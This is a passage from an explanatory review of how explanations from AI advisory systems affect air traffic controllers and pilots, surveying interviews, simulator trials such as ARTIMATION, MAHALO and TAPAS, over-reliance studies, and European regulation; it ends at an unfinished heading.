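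The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. Safety came first, and reports and talks with supervisors came last, although with eight people these differences could be due to chance. So they wanted explanations most for the tasks they cared about least. This makes some sense, because reading an explanation after the event takes no attention away from the traffic. But it means the number of requests is a poor guide to where explanations matter for safety. Two controllers also liked the idea of an AI writing the report in a way that protected them, which is a little worrying.

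Most of them also did not see explanations as a way to overcome distrust. Five said they would not need an explanation from a new system they doubted, and one pointed out that they would doubt the explanation too.

The controllers wanted little explanation while handling live traffic. One suggested a "Why?" button that shows a short text or highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. Others wanted to be able to switch explanations off, and keywords were enough for them. One preferred written explanations over speech, which is easy to mishear, and wanted them at least two or three minutes before a conflict alert. They wanted longer explanations later, during a radar playback, where they could see the traffic being explained. These are opinions about an imaginary tool, and controllers might react differently to a real one.

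### Watching two agents control traffic

Project Bluebird has built two programs that control simulated air traffic, so controllers have working software to react to. The project is a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes both programs. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and altitudes, then generates many variations and moves towards the safer and more efficient ones.

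In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching both programs, Falcon and Hawk. The display circled the aircraft that each program treated as limiting what a selected aircraft could safely do. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so the controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of its past instructions.

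The circles let the controllers find mistakes in the reasoning. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a problem. The difference in speed was 12 knots, which closes the gap by one mile every five minutes, and the controllers called it "basically nothing". They also thought Hawk was "over controlling" when it kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to navigating for itself. When one of the programs repeatedly failed to plan early, the controllers became steadily more negative about it.

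Trust fell here because the circles let the controller see Hawk's reason for an unnecessary instruction and judge it to be bad. Without them, the controller might have assumed that Hawk had a good reason.

Separate evidence suggests that the programs did not yet deserve much trust. Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade them on exercises from the basic course for NATS trainees. Neither program let two aircraft get too close, yet both received an "unsatisfactory" for safety. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. The programs sometimes gave instructions that kept aircraft apart but did not ensure they would stay apart in those circumstances. A revised Hawk passed in controlling, planning and coordination in August 2025, but still failed on safety.

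The grades don't show whether the controllers' complaints were fair, because the instructors found too little assurance while the controllers found too much caution. Controllers also judge a program by their own way of working. Falcon looks for efficient routes, which often differ from the techniques that trainees learn, so controllers could distrust a sound but unfamiliar plan as much as a bad one. Falcon's plans were also hard to take in, because it optimises an aircraft together with all the others that affect it. One controller found the result "a lot to interpret".

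### What to show, and how long it takes to use

A controller who dislikes an advisory usually has another action in mind. Fennedy and colleagues recommend a contrastive explanation for this situation, which explains why the software proposed its action instead of the controller's alternative. The software first has to identify that alternative. For example, the controller could drag a line on the radar screen to a different heading, and the software could repeat its forecast for that heading.

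One of the two airliners, A, will pass behind the other, B. The system can easily explain why it proposes turning A 10 degrees right rather than left, because a left turn would narrow the gap. But if the controller asks why B shouldn't turn instead, the truthful answer is that a 10-degree right turn by B would widen the gap to the same 9.5 miles. Making up a reason to turn A would do harm, because the controller may have a good reason to turn B.

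In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that contrastive explanations are a form of persuasion because they give reasons for the recommended action and against the others, but never the reverse. They also compare each alternative only with the recommendation, so they don't help someone choosing between two other actions.

#### Showing every safe heading at once

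A solution-space display avoids this problem by showing all the safe choices together. Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, use one called the Solution Space Diagram. For the two airliners, which start about 64 miles apart, the software would build it as follows:

1. It draws a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and two lines from A that just touch the circle. If A's movement relative to B points between those lines, the aircraft will pass too close. At 64 miles, the lines form a wedge 9 degrees wide.
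2. A controller can't command a relative movement, so the software adds B's velocity to every point in the wedge. The shifted wedge now shows the headings and speeds of A that lead to a conflict.
3. It removes the speeds that A cannot fly.

At A's present speed, the blocked headings run from about 16 degrees left of its current heading to about 2 degrees right. The controller can see without asking that a right turn of 5 degrees would just clear the blocked area, that 10 degrees would clear it comfortably, and that a left turn would have to be more than 16 degrees.

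The diagram covers only headings and speeds, so it leaves out the option of sending A down 1,000 feet. It also shows only the first step, so the controller still has to work out when A can turn back to its route. The original version didn't show how soon the aircraft would get too close, though designers can add this with colour.

Nunes and colleagues distinguish between highlighting the relevant part of the diagram and adding a sentence on why the software chose one solution over another, such as that its detour was shorter. The highlighted diagram is a justification, while the sentence describes the software's choice and is useful only if it is true. Their learned models receive the same diagram as an image, so the controller and the model start from the same picture, but the model may not use it as a controller would.

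#### Options that expire

The pilots' associations want AI to offer options and never a single outcome. That is reasonable, but options expire at different speeds. If A turns 10 degrees right, the eventual gap shrinks by about 0.9 miles for each minute of delay, so the turn still works if it starts within 4 minutes and 54 seconds. A left turn of 20 degrees would take A in front of B with a gap of 7.1 miles, but that gap shrinks by 1.8 miles for each minute of delay, so the turn works only if it starts within 69 seconds. If a list showed only the gaps, the two turns would look equally available, and a controller who spent a minute comparing them could pick the one that was about to fail.

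A confidence figure is quick to read, and the icing experiment described earlier is a good reason to show one if it is well calibrated. But in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, Ternus (2024) tested a system that the German Aerospace Center is developing for airline cockpits, and several pilots said they would need experience with its confidence level before it meant anything to them. They were much more interested in where weather information came from and how old it was, which they could check on the first flight.

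#### Detail on demand

The same system shows how designers can keep detail on separate pages. It gives each possible diversion airport an overall rating and six coloured icons, for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. A pilot who wants to know why an airport scored badly can open a page with the underlying values. Messages about the route, such as a turbulence warning, have their own page, which gives the data source and confidence level.

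Message pages work only if people open them. Several of the pilots who had these pages forgot they could open them, and did so only after a reminder. The first screen should therefore show the fact most likely to make an advisory wrong.

The system should also record what was on the screen, which details the operator opened, and when. Without this record, an explanation generated by software after an incident could include reasons the operator never saw. An investigator might then blame the operator for ignoring a warning that was two clicks away, or credit the operator with reasons that came only from the software.

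How much of this an operator can use depends on how soon the action has to start. The limits below are rough:

| Time left to act | What the operator can use |
|---|---|
| Seconds | One command, as with TCAS II |
| One or two minutes | The advisory, its expected result, a confidence figure and the main assumption |
| Several minutes | Safe headings, a few options with their time limits, answers to "why not?" |
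| Tens of minutes | Evidence for and against each option, and criteria the operator can change |
| After the event | The full record, with a playback of the traffic |

### Supporting the decision from the start

When there are tens of minutes to decide, the system doesn't have to begin with a recommendation. Miller describes two advisers called Bluster and Prudence. Bluster announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, though the names may have influenced their choice.

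Miller calls the second approach "evaluative AI". The system may first rule out unlikely options. The operator then chooses an option to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it, however likely it rates that option. In Miller's example, a doctor is looking at a skin lesion. The system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's colour and its position on the back support that diagnosis, while its uneven shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

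Miller recommends this approach for important decisions that come up rarely, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. That excludes collision avoidance and probably most routine conflicts. The approach also requires more effort from the user, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

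#### Tests with the general public

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The evidence consisted of weights like those in the earlier table of alerts, positive if they supported a price and negative if they counted against it.

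When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those who saw only the evidence. When the model was right, people who saw its prediction disagreed with it 18% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw only the evidence. Both groups took about the same amount of time.

The evidence-only display looks better on these figures, but the researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. A more accurate model would give people fewer bad predictions to resist and more good ones that they might wrongly reject. If the percentages stayed the same, the evidence-only display would do better only if the model was wrong about a quarter of the time or more. This is a rough guide, because people would probably treat a better model differently. Still, an operator with a very accurate system may make worse decisions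 without seeing its answer.

Evidence can also mislead people as badly as a recommendation can. For one house, the evidence strongly supported the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence followed it.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a subtler effect. They asked 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same with a recommendation, with evidence alone and with no help. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said that the theme was there. The researchers measured this with a threshold, c:

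c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that people accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and z converts each share to a position on the bell curve. If a person goes from accepting 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones to accepting 60% and 15%, c drops from 0.64 to 0.39, even though the person is no better at telling real themes from false ones.

A lower threshold for intervening can be acceptable, because missing a real conflict does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary turn. But the control centre should choose the threshold deliberately rather than let the screen design change it unnoticed. People who had evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as those with no help, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

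Neither study tested professionals at work, and Miller co-wrote both, as well as the original proposal. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) count only a handful of attempts to build a working system. They propose a network of arguments in which each piece of evidence supports or attacks an option. The software would calculate the strength of each option and rank them, and a user who disagreed could change a weight or add an argument. The weakness is that people may treat the top-ranked option as a recommendation.

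#### Thirty-two pilots and three emergencies

The diversion study by Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea on professionals. When an aircraft can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. The researchers gave 32 airline pilots a flight simulator and a tablet with a table of nearby airports, showing the runways, the weather, and the flying time and remaining fuel for each. Each pilot flew alone and used one of four versions:

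- The baseline version showed only the table and a map, without any AI.
- The recommendation version appeared after an emergency began. It suggested up to three airports and marked values in yellow or red if they barely met or failed the criteria.
- The continuous version made no recommendations. It marked possible problems throughout the flight, so that pilots could prepare before anything went wrong.
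- The combined version marked problems during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

The pilots faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack on the way from Tenerife to Munich, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. Nearly all chose Paris Charles de Gaulle for the engine failure and Casablanca for the heart attack, whichever version they had.

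The third case was a trap. The system recommended Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and has good ground connections. But every other flight to Hamburg would need somewhere to land too, and the system took no account of this. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The researchers counted the pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic:

| Version | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
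|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

The plain table did best. Only the difference between one and six was statistically significant, and with eight pilots in each group, the gaps between the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. The scenario also targeted information the system lacked, so it doesn't show how often such a system would help or harm on ordinary flights.

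Half of the pilots with the continuous version fell into the trap, although nobody had recommended Hanover. One likely reason is that the system had marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots knew the runway was safe, but some found the colour hard to ignore. As with the misleading house, the display steered people even without a recommendation.

Recommendations saved less time than one might expect. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster than those with the baseline, but recommendations alone were no faster than continuous support. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation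 only confirmed their plan. Pilots who hadn't prepared had to check the recommendation first.

The pilots mostly asked what the figures meant. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the system had taken into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation. Zhang and colleagues sum up the main question as "How does the information fit my intention?" Pilots could also change the criteria, and some challenged the ranking by relaxing a limit they thought unimportant to see whether their own choice would move up. One pilot who couldn't get the preferred airport recommended this way reconsidered the choice.

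Seventeen pilots favoured the recommendations and 11 opposed them. One captain compared the problem to working with a first officer, who will tend to agree if the captain names an airport first. It is therefore better to let the first officer speak first. A system could similarly withhold its recommendation until the pilot has chosen.

Ternus extended the German Aerospace Center's system from emergencies to normal flights for a similar reason, because a pilot who first uses it when an engine is on fire can't know how far to trust it. In simulator tests, 16 of 18 pilots said they would like to use it regularly. The half who had extra explanatory pages gave mostly similar trust ratings to the other half, but in the second session they felt more strongly that they had enough information to judge how far to trust the system. The ratings don't show whether either group made better decisions.

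### The two-airliner advisory in three versions

For live use, the controller needs the action, the reason for it and the assumption most likely to be wrong:

```
A: RIGHT 10 DEGREES
Now:        passes B at 4 miles (minimum 5), in 6 min
With turn:  9.5 miles
Assumes both aircraft stay level
```

A controller who agrees with the advisory can act without reading beyond the first line.

Suppose instead that the controller accepts that there is a conflict but would rather turn A left, which would keep it closer to its route. Pressing "Why?" brings up the alternatives:

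```
                 Gap          Start within
A right 10       9.5 miles    4 min 50 s    proposed
A right 5        6.8 miles    3 min 50 s
A left 10        1.6 miles    never enough
A left 20        7.1 miles    1 min 5 s
B right 10       9.5 miles    4 min 50 s

For A right 10:      large gap, small turn, most time
Against A right 10:  takes A away from its route
```

This version answers the controller's question and shows that other solutions would work. It also gives the main argument against the system's proposal, which an ordinary contrastive explanation would leave out. The time limits have to count down on the screen, or the list will soon be wrong.

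If the controller chooses the left turn and it starts too late, the incident report might read:

At 10:14:00, version 12 of a learned flight-path model forecast that aircraft A and B, both at 35,000 feet, would pass 4 miles apart at 10:20. There was no level change on record. One second later, the screen showed "A: right 10 degrees", and at 10:14:20 the controller opened the alternatives. Images of both screens were stored. The time limit for "A left 20" passed at 10:15:05. A turned left 20 degrees at 10:15:20, and the new forecast was 4.7 miles. A turned left a further 5 degrees at 10:16:20, and the two aircraft passed 6.4 miles apart at 10:21.

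Controller's statement: "I wanted to keep A near its route.
Another pilot was on the frequency until 10:15:10."
```

The report lists what the system calculated, what the screen showed and what the aircraft did, and the controller gives their own reasons. Some controllers who spoke to Fennedy and colleagues insisted on this because they wanted their own point of view in the report. Investigators can rerun the stored data through the same version of the learned model. They can also see that the left turn would have been enough if the radio had been free 15 seconds earlier.

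## What experiments with operators have found

Operators can like an explanation without making better decisions because of it. Researchers have measured whether operators like the display, trust the system, accept its advice, understand the advice, find the work less tiring and decide correctly when the advice is wrong. The last measure matters most for safety, but the aviation trials provide the least evidence about it.

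Acceptance rates are especially easy to misread. Suppose a system gives 100 advisories and 90 of them are right. Without explanations, controllers accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 76 in all. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%, or 87 in all. Acceptance has risen by 11 points, but the controllers now follow six wrong advisories instead of four. They also follow nine more right ones, which helps little if their own solutions would have been nearly as good.

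Psychologists measure how well people tell good advice from bad with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right advisories that people accept, F is the share of wrong ones they accept, and z is the same conversion as in the formula for the threshold c. In the example, d′ is 1.09 without explanations and 1.03 with them. The controllers have become readier to say yes and no better at judging. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and researchers can measure that only if some of the advice in the trial is wrong.

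### Three displays and 21 controllers

The best-known aviation trial comes from ARTIMATION, the European project that called its plainest display "Black Box". Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested three displays on 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students who were about to start work at a control centre. (The paper's abstract has ten experts and eleven students, but its description of the participants and a later paper on the same people agree on 11 and 10.)

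The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a search program that generates many sets of routes, keeps mostly the best ones and recombines them. The black-box display showed the selected routes, the instructions in order and the smallest gap between aircraft. The heat map added green zones for safe route changes and red zones for dangerous ones. The storyboard showed the solution step by step and could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do after a delay.

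For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds. They then drew the solution they wanted and answered questions. An earlier paper by Hurter and colleagues gives the average ratings of the first nine experts, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the experts rated | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
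| Wanting to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| Confidence when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Better situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| Understanding why the software chose the solution, easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| The same, hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The experts liked the black box best but trusted it least, though by a small margin. The earlier paper concluded from such differences that explanations increase trust and situation awareness, but a difference of a third of a point among nine people is very weak evidence. Across all 21 participants, trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

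The last two rows are more surprising. The researchers built the heat map and the storyboard to show why the software chose a solution, but neither made the experts feel they understood its choice any better. Perhaps a controller who sees two routes pass safely apart already knows why they solve the conflict. Hard conflicts lowered the ratings for all three displays, so there was room for the explanations to help.

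All 11 experts preferred the black box. Six students also picked it for future use, while three picked the heat map and one the storyboard. The main reason was speed. One expert remarked that controllers have "one second" to understand a proposal. Participants also complained that the heat map hid information on the radar screen and used red, which normally means a controller must act immediately. A better heat map might not have these faults.

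Students trusted the advice more than the experts did and found all three displays more acceptable. Experts tended to compare the software's solution with their own and assume that theirs was better. Students gave the two equal weight and were more likely to doubt their own when the solutions differed. Students are therefore more likely to benefit from good advice, but also to be misled by bad advice. The experts also disagreed with the software's strategy, and no display could have resolved that disagreement. The software tended to move few aircraft, while the experts would sometimes turn several so that no single flight had to take the whole detour.

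Hurter and colleagues do not report whether the solutions participants drew were safe or efficient, and they do not mention any deliberately bad advice. Their "work performance" scores are participants' opinions about how the tool would affect their work. The trial is therefore good evidence of what controllers prefer when they are in a hurry, but it provides almost none about which display would keep aircraft apart.

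### Brain activity in the same controllers

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, analysed recordings from the same 21 people, who had worn a headset with eight electrodes. They compared only the black box and the heat map. Their measure of mental workload divides the strength of one brain rhythm, theta, at the front of the head by that of another, alpha, further back:

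workload = theta (front) / alpha (back)

With mental effort, theta tends to rise and alpha to fall. The ratio was significantly lower with the heat map, for both experts and students. The choice of display accounted for about a fifth of the variation within individuals, but only 1.6% of all the variation in the recordings, because people differ so much from each other.

Cartocci and colleagues conclude that the heat map saves mental effort. It may, but a controller who has stopped checking the advice would also show less effort. Data on speed and error rates could help distinguish these explanations, but Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither.

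The two papers also contradict each other about the same participants. Both combine answers to the same two questions, about liking the interface and wanting to use the tool in future. Hurter and colleagues found significantly higher scores for the black box, while Cartocci and colleagues report significantly higher scores for the heat map. In the interviews, 17 of 21 participants chose the black box, which fits the earlier result, from Hurter and colleagues, much better.

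Ratings also did not match brain activity. A second index, based on the difference in alpha between the two sides of the forehead, is supposed to show whether a person is drawn to something. Experts scored highest on it with the storyboard, which they had rated poorly. Hurter and colleagues suggest that habit made the experts favour the familiar-looking black box in the questionnaire. That is possible, but the difference in index scores was not statistically significant, and with 11 people it could easily be noise.

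Expertise had a clearer effect than explanation on how much participants expected the tool to improve their work. Students expected far more improvement than experts did, whichever display they saw, and the choice of display made no significant difference.

### MAHALO: advice that resembles the controller's own

Controllers who reject an advisory may have wanted to solve the problem another way. Conformance is researchers' term for how closely an advisory matches what the operator would have done unaided. In MUFASA, an early project, 16 controllers received disguised replays of their own past solutions, presented as a computer's advisories. They accepted these more often and faster than advisories that differed from their own solutions.

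MAHALO, a later European project, varied conformance and transparency together. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, ran it with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that proposed turns of three kinds:

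- Personal advice followed the controller's own habits.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- Optimal advice came from a program that ignored controllers' habits and sought to keep aircraft apart with small detours.

The display also had three levels. The plainest showed only the proposed heading. The next added the Solution Space Diagram, which marks the headings that lead to a conflict. The fullest added a sentence that explained the solution and gave the gap it aimed for. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two conflicts, A and B.

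Conformance had significant effects on agreement in three of the four sets of results, but not always in the expected direction:

| Conflict | Advice with the most agreement | Advice rated most like the controller's own |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimal | Optimal |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimal | Personal and optimal |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Personal and group |

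In the first Italian conflict, controllers thought the optimal advice was more like their own solution than the advice based on their own habits was. This was probably because most of them were inconsistent in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the personal advice on patterns in only six attempts at each conflict.

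The two right-hand columns match in every row, which suggests that controllers agree with advice that looks like theirs, whatever its source. Controllers might also have called an advisory similar because they liked it, since the researchers asked both questions at the same time. But the controllers' actions mostly followed the same pattern. In the first Italian conflict, they changed the gap by an average of 0.54 miles when the advice was optimal and 1.62 miles when it was personal. In the second Swedish conflict, they changed the optimal advice the most.

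Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure. Westin and colleagues had expected more information to make controllers more favourable, but if anything it made them less so.

They found a plausible reason when they divided the controllers by how wide a gap each usually left between aircraft. Controllers whose habits were close to the optimal advice tended to respond as well or better when they saw more information, while the others tended to respond worse. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest display, the typical controller in the first group left the gap unchanged and the one in the second group changed it by 2.57 miles.

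The advisory for the two airliners shows how this could happen. "Right 10 degrees" alone reveals little about the designers' preferences. If the advisory also shows "gap 9.5 miles", a controller who likes to leave about 7 miles can see that a turn of 5 degrees would be enough. This true and useful information lowers acceptance, so a trial that measures success by acceptance would count the explanation as a failure.

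The researchers explained the split after seeing the data, so their explanation needs a new test. Seven measures, three displays and four sets of results allow 84 comparisons between the two groups, of which about four would be significant by chance. Westin and colleagues list 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction.

### TAPAS: wanting to see the effect

Controllers who are short of time have an obvious reason to do without explanations. TAPAS, a third European project, tested software for one job with plenty of time and another with very little. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes three-day simulations with staff of the Spanish air navigation company ENAIRE. It describes no version without explanations for comparison, so the results consist of what users said and did with working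 prototypes.

The first prototype was for flow managers, who plan a day ahead and prevent overcrowded sectors by delaying flights on the ground. A neural network chose the delays, and a decision tree trained to imitate it supplied the reasons. Users could follow the solution through every step of the calculation. They said they would not look at so much detail in daily work, though it might be useful in training and certification.

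These managers had hours to read explanations but still wanted few of them. They already relied on CASA, a program that allocates delays across Europe. They regard it as a black box but trust it because it works. They did want to know how much delay a plan would save and how many flights it would affect. They also wanted a guarantee that the software would not favour particular airlines or countries, which a good record of relieving crowded sectors would not provide.

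The other prototype helped controllers with conflicts in the next ten minutes. It listed the aircraft, the time left, the expected gap and possible instructions, but didn't explain how its neural network had chosen them. Controllers found this sufficient and usually accepted a workable solution even if they would have chosen another. This makes conformance look less important than it did in MAHALO. Unlike the pilots' associations, the controllers preferred to see one solution by default and look up others if they wished.

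At the highest level of automation, the software acted and the controllers supervised. In every run where the researchers made the software malfunction, the controller noticed and took over. Valle and colleagues point out that well-trained controllers would be expected to do this. The participants worried about what would happen after years of only watching, which a three-day simulation cannot test.

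Users appreciated explanations while learning the system, then largely stopped consulting them. In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, the project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, compares this to chess, where some moves need no explanation and others need a lot. He argues that beyond a certain point, more explanation adds nothing and users have to trust the underlying logic.

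### Explanations that make bad advice convincing

Trust in a system is useful only if the system is reliable. Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI*, tested software that predicted which runway exit a landing aircraft would take and named the three factors that contributed most to each prediction. Twelve participants completed 67 trials in unusual situations. Their trust, mental load and complacency all rose with how transparent the software seemed to them, even though its predictions were not very accurate.

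The participants judged the transparency themselves, so trusting the software may have made it seem clearer to them, rather than the reverse. The result is still a reason not to treat trust as a goal. In an earlier experiment, 13 commercial pilots reported the most trust in an emergency-landing aid when it gave the reasons for its recommendations. On its own, that result could equally mean that the reasons made the aid better or that they made it more persuasive.

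In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked members of the public to classify product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. People did better with the model than without it. Adding explanations didn't improve their results beyond what showing the model's confidence did, but it made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks had little in common with control-room work, and the models are now old, but the experiment shows how an explanation can cause over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice.

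Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a more relevant test in 2023, with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with breathing trouble and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. Some of the models that then helped them were ordinary, while others had a deliberate bias, such as predicting pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73%, in percentage points:

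| Model | Without explanation | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not reliably expose the biased models, though in principle they could have done so by highlighting parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. The difference of about two points between the biased models with and without heat maps could easily be due to chance. A biased model did far more harm than any explanation undid, so a hospital would gain more from finding the bias before buying the system.

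In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Experiments with explanations showed no significant advantage over those without, but the two groups may also have differed in their tasks and participants, which weakens this comparison. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about people working with today's much stronger models.

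### Trials in which more information helped

Some results are more encouraging. In a 2016 study by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, 30 people who were not professional operators directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants who saw the software's reasoning made better use of good advice and rejected bad advice more often, with no measurable increase in workload. They could check the stated reasons against the mission's requirements, which is much easier than interpreting a coloured patch on an X-ray.

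In 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 such experiments from safety-critical fields. They found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people had to respond to proposals or supervise the software. Reviews like this use "transparency" for many kinds of information, including what the software is doing now and what it predicts will happen next.

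In a 2021 study, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. The operators performed better when their screens showed what the plant's ordinary automation was doing. The benefit was less clear for a more autonomous agent. The result supports giving operators the information that pilots lacked when their flight computers surprised them. The study did not test whether operators handle advice better when they know the reasons for it.

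### Why the aviation results are so weak

Poor explanations are part of the answer. The ARTIMATION researchers admit that their displays were dense and that participants may have needed more training. A map that covers the radar picture is a poor test of whether reasons are useful. By contrast, the simple circles that Procter and colleagues tested let controllers spot mistakes in the software's reasoning.

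Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reading directly in 2023, in five experiments with 731 members of the public, most of which involved finding the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much quicker to check. They made little difference when checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. A controller can often solve a two-aircraft conflict in seconds, so an explanation has to be very quick to be worth reading. Researchers can use this reading to excuse any failure by saying afterwards that the explanation was badly chosen. They can avoid that by predicting in advance which display will expose a particular error.

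Experts may also have needed no explanation. Participants in ARTIMATION thought the software was of little use when only two aircraft were in conflict, and both of MAHALO's conflicts involved only two. Research in medicine suggests the same. In 2023, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave doctors correct advice about X-rays, with or without marks on the image. The marked advice helped non-radiologists considerably more than it helped radiologists.

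But expertise cannot fully explain the preference for the black box, because most of ARTIMATION's students shared it. Even experts, such as the airline pilots who fell into the Hanover trap, need to know what the software has left out.

The samples were certainly too small to settle the matter. Suppose an explanation halves the share of wrong advisories that controllers accept, from 40% to 20%. The number of wrong advisories needed for each display, to have an 80% chance of detecting this, is roughly

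n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.2, a study needs about 80 decisions on wrong advisories for each display. ARTIMATION had 21 participants and two scored conflicts per display, so it collected 42 decisions per display. If one advisory in ten were wrong, a study would need about 800 decisions per display, or 38 from each of 21 participants. Having each controller try every display reduces the number somewhat, but repeated decisions by the same person add less information than decisions by different people.

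Small sample size is a weaker explanation for the lack of a clear transparency effect in MAHALO. Its 32 controllers were enough to reveal effects of conformance, so an equally large and consistent effect of transparency would probably have appeared too. Either the effect was small, or opposite effects cancelled out because the information pleased some controllers and gave others a reason to object. The split by preferred gap favours the second explanation.

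The choice of advice is a more serious weakness than the number of participants. If nearly all the advice is sound, explanations take up time in every case, but the trial never includes the cases in which they could save lives. MAHALO's optimal advisories aimed for gaps of 6.6 to 10.7 miles, all above the legal minimum, so rejecting one was a matter of preference. When researchers did include wrong advice, the results depended on the type of explanation. Mercado's participants benefited from reasons they could check, but heat maps did little for Jabbour's clinicians. This suggests that a trial must include wrong advice to show a benefit from explanations, though it may still find none.

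Explanations may be most useful outside live operations. Participants in both ARTIMATION and TAPAS said so, and the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed wanted them most for reports. This evidence is all opinion, because none of these trials trained one group with explanations and another without and then compared how they handled faulty advice. Such a trial would also have to look for harm. Two participants in ARTIMATION warned that students who meet the software too early might copy its methods before developing their own, and would later struggle to notice its mistakes.

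## What aviation regulators and EU law require

European regulators acted before trials had shown whether explanations help operators. EASA already wants developers to explain their systems' outputs to end users, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for people to interpret their outputs. But EASA's AI texts are still guidance and proposals, and the Act applies to aircraft and air traffic control only indirectly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no comparable list of requirements for explanations, and it is already deploying an AI planning tool nationwide.

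### The same turn at different levels of authority

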